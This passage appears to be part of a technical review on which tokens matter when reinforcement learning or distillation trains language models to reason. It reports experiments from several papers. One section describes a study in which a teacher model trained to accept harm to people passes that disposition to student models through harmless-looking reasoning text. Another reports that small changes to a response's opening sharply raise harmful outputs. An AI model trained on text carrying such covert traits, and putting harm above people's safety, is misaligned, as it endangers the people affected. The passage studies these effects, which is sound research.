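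If the same 5% share holds among DAPO's 280 changed tokens, each response contains about 14 tokens that the base model would almost never have written. *Sparse but Critical* raises the possibility that these tokens contribute to DAPO's larger gains but does not test them separately. Swapping every divergent token except these would directly test how much the improvement depends on them.

SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the base model was uncertain, but DAPO also changed some that the base model had made with confidence, so entropy would miss some of the changes.

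Accuracy collapsed in the reverse swaps, even though most of the base model's substitutes looked plausible and many looked interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. This seems to contradict the idea that synonyms are harmless, and Meng and colleagues conclude that reasoning can be sensitive to such choices. But they looked at which pairs of tokens were common among the swaps, not at which swaps lowered accuracy. A few harmful substitutions among many neutral ones would produce the same collapse.

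### Which measure finds the important tokens

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, by an overlapping group at Alibaba, uses the same idea to compare ways of choosing positions. The base model draws a token, a rule decides whether to replace it, and any replacement comes from the trained model. The entropy rule replaces the token when the base model's entropy is high, and the divergence rule does so when the models' predictions differ strongly. The third rule uses the signed change in the log-probability of the token just drawn:

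Δ(w) = log P_trained(w) − log P_base(w)

It replaces the token when Δ falls below a negative threshold. At a threshold of −0.5, for example, it replaces any token whose probability fell by more than about 39% during training.

The team tested three pairs of base and trained models with 14 or 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024. All three rules could bring the base model to roughly the trained model's accuracy, but the signed rule needed the fewest replacements, followed by divergence and then entropy. With the signed rule, replacing 8.8% of tokens brought the base model in the DAPO pair to 52.0%, compared with 52.6% for the trained model. In the UniReason pair, replacing 5.4% brought the base model to 53.7%, compared with 54.6% for the trained model. Replacing tokens at random raised accuracy much more slowly.

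The poor result for entropy agrees with the evidence from cliff tokens that high entropy produces many false alarms. At a replacement rate of about 8%, the entropy rule mostly brought in connecting words such as "Thus", while the other two rules brought in more mathematical symbols.

Some of the signed rule's lead comes from keeping the base model's good tokens rather than from finding better positions. It can do this because Δ depends on which token the base model drew, whereas entropy and divergence depend only on the prefix. Suppose training raises the probability of a good token from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of the only alternative from 0.4 to 0.1. A divergence rule that selects this position replaces the token every time, even when the base model drew the good one. The signed rule replaces only the bad token, so it makes 60% fewer replacements and ends up with the good token 0.6 +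 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the trained model.

Accuracy did not rise steadily with more replacements either. For the third pair, Open-Reasoner-Zero, it fell from 46.2% with 10.8% of tokens replaced to 42.8% with 12.7%. Fluctuations this large make it uncertain exactly what percentage of tokens a rule must replace to match the trained model, but the rules ranked in the same order for all three pairs and for several variants of entropy and divergence. The tests share a benchmark and some authors with *Sparse but Critical*, so they do not independently replicate its results.

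A token's value depends on the model that continues the text. On a few problems, replacing a few tokens lowered accuracy, and replacing more then raised it. The team read these responses and found that the trained model had sometimes introduced an option that the base model was unfamiliar with and could not continue coherently. With more replacements, the trained model could also guide what came next.

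The paper links the sparsity to larger training gradients on improbable tokens, an explanation that matters mainly for how to weight the training signal.

### When the first two tokens are enough

In all these comparisons, the models differed most near the start of a response. For some models, the opening seems to account for nearly all of the effect of training.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response and let it write the rest. They chose the opening without using any correct answers:

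1. A search finds the 20 two-token openings that the model is most likely to produce, averaged over 100 training problems.
2. The model continues each opening 16 times on each of 30 problems.
3. The software discards openings that too often lead to no answer, then picks the one whose answers agree most, measured by the entropy of the answer distribution.

For the base model Olmo-3-7B, the method selected an opening made up of a token containing a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay". With this opening, 78% of single attempts on MATH-500 succeeded, up from 42%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised the success rate from 72% to 87%, the same as the trained version. The openings also helped on three other mathematics tests, but on a programming test only Olmo improved.

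Responses became longer, with Olmo's average rising from 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Length does not explain the gain, because some other openings produced responses twice as long and scored below the unmodified model. The "Okay" opening also stayed ahead when Wang and colleagues cut all responses to the same length, at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more.

Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's two-token opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. If base Olmo succeeds 78% of the time after its good opening and 42% of the time overall, it must succeed about 36% of the time after other openings. By a rough calculation, raising the good opening's probability to 0.65 and changing nothing else would bring overall success to about 63%, which is more than half of the gain from 42% to 75%. Other openings that training favours probably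 supply much of the rest, because the base model reached the trained model's accuracy when it continued openings that the trained model had written.

Choosing "Answer" instead of "Okay" does harm because it leads Olmo to give a short answer without showing any working. The choice between "Okay" and "Alright", used earlier as an example of harmless variation in wording, may well be harmless. The effect of "Okay" also depends on where it appears. When Wang and colleagues inserted it at the start of the first or second paragraph, Olmo solved about 70% of the problems, compared with 38% without it. Inserting it at the start of later paragraphs lowered the score to between 23% and 30%.

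Olmo also has a clear example of a very improbable token that is consequential. Directly after the prompt, without the full stop and line breaks, "Okay" ranks 542nd on average among possible next tokens, but forcing it there raises accuracy to 74.9%. Ordinary sampling would almost never reveal this effect, and neither would a search like Forking Paths Analysis, which considers at most ten candidates per position.

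The effect comes from associations in the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in the middle stage of Olmo's training. Wang and colleagues repeated this stage on a smaller version of the data in which they replaced "Okay" with "chicken" throughout. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay" in that model. "Okay" still worked, probably because the model had learned the association even earlier. When they also changed the data so that "Okay" introduced questions, accuracy with that opening fell to 0.2%.

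Small differences in how a response opens also affect safety. Wang and colleagues gave Olmo 200 unsafe requests. Its responses were harmful 0.2% of the time when they began with a full stop, line breaks and "Okay", and 42.4% of the time when they began with a space, "Okay" and a comma. A reviewer would have little reason to treat these openings as different decisions.

These results apply to reinforcement learning on a base model, without the other training stages that commercial models go through. The search found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. The large gains for Olmo probably depend on the model having already learned to reason from texts that nearly all begin the same way. This may also be why two tokens were enough for Olmo, while Qwen2.5-32B needed 280 to match its DAPO version.

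### An improbable opening that training made dominant

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained each of two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, separately with rewards for correct mathematical answers and with rewards for following explicit instructions, such as those about format and length. On AIME problems, the trained models diverged from their base models 10 to 107 times as much at the first token as they did on average in the interior of the response.

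At the 10% of positions with the highest divergence, between 89% and 99% of the trained models' top choices were already in the base model's top three. Meng and colleagues found much the same, and the two papers share an author. The first token, where the models differed most, was an exception. After training on instructions, both models' top choice for opening an AIME solution was "Answer". The base models had given the trained models' top choices for the first token average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%, with median ranks of 14.5 and 18.

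As "Answer" became the dominant opening, the models solved fewer mathematics problems, even with 32 attempts at each. To test whether the opening was responsible, Wei and colleagues forced the instruction-trained models to start as the base model would, or with the beginning of a step-by-step solution. Both models then solved more problems at least once. The models could therefore still solve these problems, but they rarely started in a way that used this ability.

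The opposite test gave less consistent results. Forcing the base model to open with a direct answer reduced the number of problems that Qwen3-8B-Base could solve, but left that number unchanged or raised it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each type of training had only one run per model, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. There is good evidence that openings matter, but the effect of a particular opening varies by model. This sensitivity to openings is also a reason to vary the first token deliberately during training.

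### Tokens that carry a teacher's behaviour

Differences between two models can also affect a third model that learns from their texts. In *distillation*, developers train a student model on responses that a teacher model wrote. Tang and Yen (2026) asked in *Imprinting* whether a teacher's attitude to harm passes to the student through responses unrelated to harm.

Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B as teacher models, one to accept risks to people for the sake of operational goals and the other to avoid such risks. Both teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct responses. They trained separate student models on each teacher's responses, then tested the students in scenarios where an AI agent must choose between its objective and avoiding harm to people. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option much more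 often.

To find the source of this difference, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same prefixes. They called a token in a response a *divergence token* if it was the most probable next token for the teacher that wrote the response but not for the other teacher. Only about 2% of tokens qualified. These were mostly ordinary words, and the same word could qualify in one place but not in another. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's responses.

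They then trained new students without asking them to predict these tokens. As a control, they left out the same number of random tokens instead. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

| Student | Tokens left out | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 points |
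| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 points |

Compared with the random control, leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the gap by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen. Tang and Yen also repeated the ordinary training with different random seeds to see how much the gap varied. The result for Granite is fairly convincing, because the remaining gap of 9.5 points is well below the range of 16.7 to 23.5 points across seeds. The result for Qwen could be chance, because the remaining gap of 19.6 points is within the range of 18.7 to 27.7 points.

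A significant gap remained in both students, so the divergence tokens account for at most part of the behaviour. The definition compares only the teachers' top choices, so it misses positions where both teachers favour the same word but give it different probabilities. The excluded tokens also stayed in the text as context for later tokens. The difference between the students also persisted when other models paraphrased the responses before training.

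Tang and Yen also ran a version in which the students wrote the responses and the teachers only supplied probabilities for them. Students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often, by 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite. The teachers' probabilities can therefore transmit the behaviour without teacher-written text.

These divergence tokens differ from the decision points in a mathematical solution. Both teachers reached the correct answer, so replacing one of these tokens might not have changed the result. In that case, resampling the teacher's response and checking its answer would not show that the token mattered, even though training on it changed how another model behaved.

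## Weighting the training signal toward uncertain or improbable tokens

If reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions at only a few positions, training on a few positions might be enough. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* tested this idea in June 2025. It used entropy to choose the positions and trained on them with DAPO, the variant of GRPO also used to train one of the models in *Sparse but Critical*.

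DAPO collects a batch of responses and then updates the model several times. The model soon differs from the version that wrote the responses, so the objective uses the ratio r of each token's new probability to its old one. With the entropy mask, training maximizes

J = (1/N) Σ 1[H ≥ τ] × min( r Â, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) Â )

The sum runs over all N tokens, and Â is the response's advantage, which is the same for each of its tokens. The clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.28, so a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 28% in a right answer or fallen by 20% in a wrong one. The only addition to ordinary DAPO is the term 1[H ≥ τ], which equals 1 where the entropy is at least τ and 0 elsewhere. The software resets τ for every batch so that 20% of the tokens meet the threshold.

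The table compares this with training on all tokens, using 16 responses to each question. The average covers six mathematics tests.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
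| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

The 8B gains are within sampling error. The 32B gains exceed it, but two training runs with the same recipe can also differ by several points. Qwen3-8B did much worse when trained on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy than when trained on all tokens. Keeping the 10% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy, instead of 20%, made little difference to its performance.

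These comparisons lack a control trained on a random 20% of tokens, so they can't separate the benefit of choosing tokens by entropy from the benefit of training on fewer tokens. Most of the runs in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also didn't reproduce the gains. On Qwen3-14B-Base, the entropy mask averaged 55.9 over five tests, compared with 56.2 for training on all tokens with DAPO's wider clip. With only one update per batch, the mask scored 57.5 and plain GRPO 57.4. On Qwen2.5-32B, the mask gained about 2 points in the single-update setting and nothing in the other.

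Response length may explain the difference. Masked training made every model write longer responses, and the 14B model's responses to AIME problems grew from about 7,500 tokens to 12,000. Huang and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens during training, which would have prevented much of that growth.

### Why improbable tokens already dominate

Even without a mask, training doesn't treat all tokens equally. For a token y that the clip has not cut off, the gradient of the objective is w times the gradient of log P(y), where w = rÂ. At temperature 1,

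log P(y) = s(y) − log Σᵥ exp(s(v))

A small increase in the token's own score s(y) raises log P(y) at a rate of 1 − P(y). A small increase in the score of another token v lowers it at a rate of P(v). The probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − P(y), so the absolute values of all these rates, multiplied by |w|, sum to

2|w| (1 − P(y))

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* proves this as a lemma. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the total is 0.02|w|. At a probability of 0.05 it is 1.90|w|, which is 95 times as large.

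The lemma concerns only the scores at the network's output. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends it to earlier layers, proving that the gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − P(y). Those multiples can be very far apart in a deep network, so the proof alone guarantees little. But in the paper's measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − P(y).

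Improbable tokens are rare, which partly offsets their large gradients. A top token with probability P₁ contributes P₁(1 − P₁) on average to the summed gradient size, up to a common factor. The other candidates together contribute Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), which is at least as large, and equal when there are only two candidates. So if |w| is about the same for all tokens and the model samples from its full probabilities, tokens that were not the top choice account for at least half of the summed gradient size. In *Cliff Tokens*, such tokens made up only 3% to 5% of the text.

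About half of the tokens in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* came from positions with entropy below 0.01 nats, where the top token has a probability above 99.8%. The entropy mask removes these tokens, most of which had almost no gradient. But it also removes improbable tokens with large gradients at confident positions, such as "2021" in the head-of-state example. Training with the mask would ignore that token's gradient of 1.94|w| but still learn from the harmless choice between "Wait" and "Let".

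An entropy weight sets how much the model learns from a token, but it does not show that the token caused the outcome. The same is true of the factor 1 − P(y), which happens to equal the most that a token can change the chance of success. In the earlier examples, "Alright" and "2021" both have a probability of 0.03, so GRPO penalizes both equally in a wrong answer, although only "2021" contributed to the error.

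### Damping improbable tokens or reinforcing them

Yang and colleagues think improbable tokens already have too much influence. They trained a model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one test, they updated the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25. This changed the probabilities of the most probable tokens more than an update using only those most probable tokens did. The model shares its parameters across all positions, so a large update from one token also affects others.

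They also looked at tokens in responses with a positive advantage, whose probabilities should in theory rise. Among those that started above 0.75, slightly fewer than half rose. They treat this as an error caused by the improbable tokens, but one would also expect a result near half if most of the high-probability tokens are neutral and, as Pang and Wang showed, the opposing pushes on them cancel.

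Their simplest remedy, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by

αP + (1 − α) = 1 − α(1 − P)

This correction is mild. With α = 0.3, the setting for the puzzles, the gradient of a token with probability 0.05 drops from 95 times that of a token with probability 0.99 to 68 times. With α = 0.1, the setting for mathematics, the ratio is still 86.

A second remedy, Lopti, updates the model first on tokens with probabilities up to 0.5, then on the rest. The later update can repair some of the side effects of the earlier one. With the order reversed, training did worse than plain GRPO and eventually collapsed.

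On the puzzles, reweighting improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9% relative to GRPO, Lopti by 38.5%, and both together by 46.2%. The gains were largest on puzzles with many characters. The gains on mathematics were much smaller. With one training set, the average score rose from 39.0 to 40.0 with reweighting and to 39.6 with Lopti. With another, it rose from 39.8 to 41.1 with reweighting and to 40.7 with Lopti.

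*On the Direction of RLVR Updates* recommends the opposite. Its rule multiplies the advantage by

1 + α(1 − P)

This is the damping formula with the sign of α reversed. The paper tests both rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table averages results over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another school competition. Pass@16 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
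|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 42.1 | 57.9 |
| DAPO with damping | 43.1 | 53.6 |
| DAPO with upweighting | 43.8 | 62.3 |

Both rules raised average accuracy, even though they change the same quantity in opposite directions. The gains are small, and differences between training runs could easily account for 1 or 2 points. The damping gain came almost entirely from AMC, where accuracy rose by 7 points. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by nearly 5 points.

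The gap in Pass@16 is larger and suggests that damping left the model with fewer ways to solve a problem. But the damping run also used an upper clip of 1.24, because training was unstable at 1.28. A tighter clip limits how fast an improbable token can become more likely, so the clip alone could have reduced variety. On Qwen3-8B-Base, upweighting raised average accuracy from 44.3 to 46.8 and Pass@16 from 69.2 to 72.5, but the paper doesn't report a damping run for that model.

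The paper's other argument for improbable tokens is a filtering experiment. Applying top-p truncation while the model wrote its training responses lowered accuracy substantially even at a threshold of 0.95, and lower thresholds did more damage. This is good evidence that training samples need to include improbable tokens, since a useful continuation that the model never tries can't earn a reward. It is weak evidence for giving those tokens extra weight, because the experiment changed which texts the model wrote. Yang and colleagues' damping leaves all the improbable tokens in the samples, so the experiment doesn't test it.

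### Protecting improbable tokens from penalties

Huang and colleagues call words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however" *reasoning sparks* because they can start a new line of reasoning. In their GRPO runs, the model gradually stopped using these words where they had a low probability. It still wrote "wait", but mostly where the word already had a high probability. Adding a general bonus for entropy made things worse, because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine".

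Their method, Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg), adds a penalty that applies to a token only under three conditions:

- Its probability is among the lowest 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger model).
- Its probability is above 2% of the top token's probability.
- It appears in a response with a negative advantage.

The 2% limit separates sparks from noise. At each qualifying position, the software deletes every candidate below the limit and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from this filtered distribution to the model's own, which grows when the model gives little probability to a token that the filter kept.

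Suppose "So" has a probability of 0.90, "Wait" has 0.06, and the remaining 0.04 is spread over many words, each below the limit of 0.018. The filtered distribution gives "So" 0.9375 and "Wait" 0.0625.

The justification for the limit is that, among candidates with a probability of at most 0.1, exploratory words had a higher average probability than irrelevant ones throughout training. The researchers averaged over only a few words, which they picked by hand. The filter does not measure whether a token helps. It would keep "2021", which has a probability of 3% against 97% for "2024", and could then prevent a penalty that the token should receive. It would almost certainly discard "Okay" directly after the prompt in Olmo, although that opening greatly raises accuracy.

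On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17 on five mathematics tests with a single update per batch. This is 2.66 points above the entropy mask, the next best method, and 2.74 above plain GRPO. Each figure is the best score during training, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate more. A separate run on Qwen2.5-32B stayed stable for about 3,000 steps and 81,204 GPU-hours. The comparison runs at that size covered only about 800 steps, so they don't show how many of the other methods would also have stayed stable for 3,000.

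The mathematics casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. With a single update per batch, the software builds the filtered distribution from the model's current probabilities, and the divergence reduces to −log Z, where Z is the total probability of the tokens that the filter kept. In the example, Z is 0.96, and the penalty raises the score of "Wait" by 0.0625 − 0.06 = 0.0025, in units of the learning rate. The ordinary update for a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 lowers the same score by 0.94, nearly 400 times as much. The penalty therefore barely protects "Wait" and mostly moves probability from the discarded words to "So".

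If the gain is real, it probably comes from suppressing noise. Protection could be stronger when the model is updated several times per batch, because the filtered distribution stays fixed while the model moves away from it. In that setting, Lp-Reg scored 57.1, well above GRPO's 51.1 but slightly below the best alternative at 57.3. This version of Lp-Reg also uses a much looser clip than GRPO, which could explain its lead.

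One of the ablations does support choosing tokens by probability rather than entropy. When Huang and colleagues applied the same penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, the gain disappeared. In their samples, the highest-entropy tokens were often formatting or mathematical commands such as "sqrt", while the least probable ones included "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps". *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found words like "wait" and "however" among those with the highest entropy, but it averaged entropy by word and studied a finished reasoning model instead of a base model.

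### How far the methods conflict

This table shows what each of the three methods does to an improbable token, compared with ordinary training. The methods don't divide neatly into one that suppresses such tokens and two that favour them.

| Method | In a right answer | In a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Damping | Raises its probability less | Lowers its probability less |
| Upweighting | Raises its probability more | Lowers its probability more |
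| Lp-Reg | No change | Slightly offsets the reduction |

Damping and upweighting conflict everywhere. But in wrong answers, Lp-Reg acts in the same direction as damping and against upweighting.

Weighting by token probability also has a side effect that an entropy mask avoids. Suppose a text has already gone wrong, so that all later tokens receive a negative advantage on average, and the model now makes a harmless choice between "Okay" at 0.97 and "Alright" at 0.03. In ordinary training, the updates to this choice cancel out because the model rarely writes "Alright", which lowers that word's score a lot, and usually writes "Okay", which raises the score of "Alright" a little.

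Damping weakens the large downward push on "Alright", so the word gradually becomes more common, while upweighting makes it less common. Both effects reverse in a text that is going well. An entropy mask keeps or drops the two options together, so the pushes still cancel.

To encourage exploration in both right and wrong answers, a rule would have to give improbable tokens more weight in right answers and less in wrong ones. Neither Yang and colleagues' formula nor the one in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates* accounts for the sign of the advantage. Applying each rule to right answers alone and to wrong answers alone, with the same clip and several runs of each, would show which part of the rule matters.

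The cancellation may also explain why masking high-probability tokens clearly hurt GRPO on the logic puzzles, while masking low-entropy positions helped or did no harm in mathematics. At a fork with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a model trained with the entropy mask learns from both options. With high-probability tokens masked, it learns only when it takes the less likely option, and the general drift of the text then pushes that option's probability up or down with nothing to balance it.

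### Confident tokens that a teacher disputes

These weights barely help correct a mistake that the model is nearly certain to make. If the model gives "54" a probability of 99.9% after "7 × 8 =", the gradient is only 0.002|w|, and the entropy mask removes even that. *On-policy distillation* can reveal such mistakes by using a teacher model. The student writes a response, the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every position, and the update moves the student toward them. Every token gets its own signal, but that signal reflects how likely the token is under the teacher rather than how it affects the answer.

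*TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) sorts positions by the student's entropy and by how much the teacher and student disagree. It emphasizes positions with low entropy and high disagreement, which make up 3% to 15% of tokens. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student trained only on the selected tokens, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

| Selected tokens | Share kept | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
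|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 76.7 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| High entropy | 50% | 78.6 | 23.8 | 20.7 |
| High entropy | 10% | 70.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 |
| High disagreement | 10% | 74.3 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| High disagreement, low entropy | 10% | 76.1 | 21.5 | 17.1 |
| High entropy or high disagreement | 50% | 79.1 | 25.7 | 21.9 |

Selecting tokens by entropy alone clearly misses useful ones, since training on confident, disputed tokens comes close to full training on two of the three tests. It's hard to say how much better these tokens are than random ones, because there is no comparison with a random 10%. More convincingly, training on them beat training on an equal number of tokens chosen by disagreement alone, by about 2 points on each test. In a travel-planning task, training on 20% of tokens, again chosen for being confident and disputed, also beat training on all of them, by 12.6 to 11.7 with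 one teacher and 13.6 to 12.8 with another.

The last row uses a combined score,

s = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − d)

where h is the entropy and d the disagreement, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is high when either is high. At 20% of tokens, this score beat entropy by 1.7 to 3.5 points. But Xu and colleagues took the top-scoring tokens in one case and drew tokens at random in proportion to entropy in the other, so part of the advantage may come from how they selected and not from the score.

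The most confident mistakes remain hard to correct even with a teacher. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from student to teacher. Its gradient on the logit of token v is P(v) × [log(P(v)/Q(v)) − D], where P is the student's probability and Q the teacher's. In one published example, the student gives "k" a probability of 99.8% and the teacher gives it 30%, but the gradient on "k" is only about 0.01. In another, the student gives the digit "0" a probability of 91% and the teacher gives it 3%, and the gradient is about 0.37. Xu and colleagues describe the "k" position as one of the strongest corrective signals in its batch. That description is based on the score they used to select it, and the training loss barely changes the student's prediction there.

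The digit example also shows that disagreement between student and teacher doesn't reliably locate errors. The student adds 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4 and writes 190. The correct sum is 200, so the student's first wrong digit is the "1". The flagged position is the third digit, where the teacher's most probable choice, "6", would also give a wrong sum, 196.

### One or two tokens per response

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, took selection much further. They also used on-policy distillation, with a reward for each token the student wrote:

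reward = log P_teacher − log P_student

They then trained on only the highest-reward token in each response, only the lowest-reward token, or both. As controls, they trained on one random token per response, or on a random 0.1% of tokens, about three per response. The table shows average accuracy on three competition tests for three of their nine model pairs.

| Student and teacher | Before | All tokens | One random | Random 0.1% | Lowest reward | Highest reward | Both |
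|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 30B teacher | 8.7 | 27.5 | 15.6 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO-trained 4B teacher | 6.1 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4B teacher | 19.3 | 47.5 | 29.9 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

Training on the chosen tokens often matched full training. Training on one random token did not, but it still produced 37% to 47% of the improvement. Three random tokens produced about 90% of it in two of the pairs and 53% in the other. Very small random samples of the teacher's signal push the student in much the same direction, so most of that signal must be redundant, which weakens the case that the chosen tokens were uniquely important.

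Liu and colleagues report that at least one sparse method matched full training in two of the nine pairs and beat it in the other seven. They picked the best of six methods after seeing the results, which favours the sparse methods, and many of the differences are only 1 or 2 points.

The token count also understates how much signal the chosen tokens carry. The highest rewards were typically above 3, which means the teacher's probability for the token was more than 20 times the student's. The student's probability was therefore below 5%, so by the gradient lemma the token produces a large update. The lowest rewards were typically below −16. A random token usually has a reward near zero and a probability near 1, so it contributes almost nothing. A fairer control would match the total size of the gradient as well as the number of tokens.

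Liu and colleagues read the chosen tokens from the first 20 steps of one run. Most of the tokens with the lowest rewards were correct. They included formatting, ordinary words and digits such as the 2 in 13 × 12 = 156. Only a small fraction were errors, such as giving 272 as the least common multiple of 15 and 16. So training on these tokens improved the student's reasoning, but not mainly by correcting its mistakes.

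When the 8-billion-parameter student trained on only the highest-reward tokens, its divergence from the teacher rose from 0.27 to 1.12 while its accuracy slightly exceeded the teacher's, so the training didn't simply make it imitate the teacher.

Such sparse training mainly saves memory, because the student still has to write every response in full. It also needs an informative signal for each token. Liu and colleagues tried it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to estimate each token's advantage. Sparse training improved the model, but full PPO, when it worked, produced correct answers more reliably. With an earlier version of the training software, full PPO failed while several sparse variants succeeded, so the comparison may depend on the software.

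Extremely sparse training with GRPO brought no improvement in preliminary experiments. GRPO gives the whole response a single number, which doesn't show which tokens were good or bad, and choosing fewer tokens can't add that information.

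## Estimating credit by running again from chosen points

GRPO's single number doesn't distinguish between parts of a response, but new continuations can provide that information. The model generates several continuations from just before a stretch of text and several from just after it. The success rate from after the stretch minus the success rate from before it estimates the advantage of the whole stretch.

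Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, which first appeared in October 2024, brought this idea to the training of language models. They started from PPO, whose second network, the *critic* or value network, predicts the chance of success at each token. VinePPO replaces these predictions with measurements:

1. The model writes a solution, and software splits it into steps.
2. From the start of each step, the model writes K continuations, nine by default. The share that reaches the right answer is the estimated success probability at that point.
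3. Every token in a step receives the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it.
4. The model trains on the original solution. The continuations serve only to produce the estimates.

The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after training.

| Model and test | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
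| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed fewer updates, and on MATH it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger.

### Why critics miss the important steps

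Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the critic against success rates from 256 continuations per step. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one little more often than chance for most of the training run. VinePPO's estimates did much better on the same test, so the steps differed enough to rank. Yet the critic looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, where it scored 0.7 to 0.9. A critic can score well on that measure by learning which problems are easy, without learning which steps affect the outcome.

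Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The measured chance of success jumped within a response while the critic's prediction stayed nearly flat. They trace this partly to the training target, which is the final result R at every token. For predictions v₁ to v_T with mean v̄, the average squared error splits into two parts:

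(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part penalizes any variation within a response. This can't be the whole explanation, because the squared error, averaged over many responses, is still lowest when each prediction equals the true success probability. The penalty matters when the critic has too little data to tell neighbouring prefixes apart. The paper's other explanation fits this better. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so training on all of them mostly repeats the same update. Training the critic on only a few well-separated positions per response reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on how far into the response the error was measured.

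Critics can still work well, though. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added seven techniques to PPO and beat GRPO and DAPO on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopted some earlier remedies, such as training the critic in advance, and found them insufficient. It instead has the critic reason in words before giving an estimate.

### How many continuations a difference takes

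With 16 continuations on each side, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 0.18, by the same formula as for cliff tokens. That is nearly as large as a real effect of 0.2. The last column below gives the chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, using a test that falsely flags 5% of segments with no effect.

| Continuations on each side | Standard error near 50% | Chance of detecting the rise |
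|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 20% |
| 32 | 0.13 | 36% |
| 64 | 0.09 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 81% |

Testing every token of a 1,000-token response with 100 continuations, averaging 500 tokens each, would take 50 million tokens. It would also produce about 50 false alarms, although on average at most 6.25 tokens per response can have an effect of the size being tested for. Cutting the false alarms to about one per response takes roughly 200 continuations per token tested, or 100 million tokens in total. A single training update often uses a hundred or more responses, so testing all of them could take 10 billion tokens or more.

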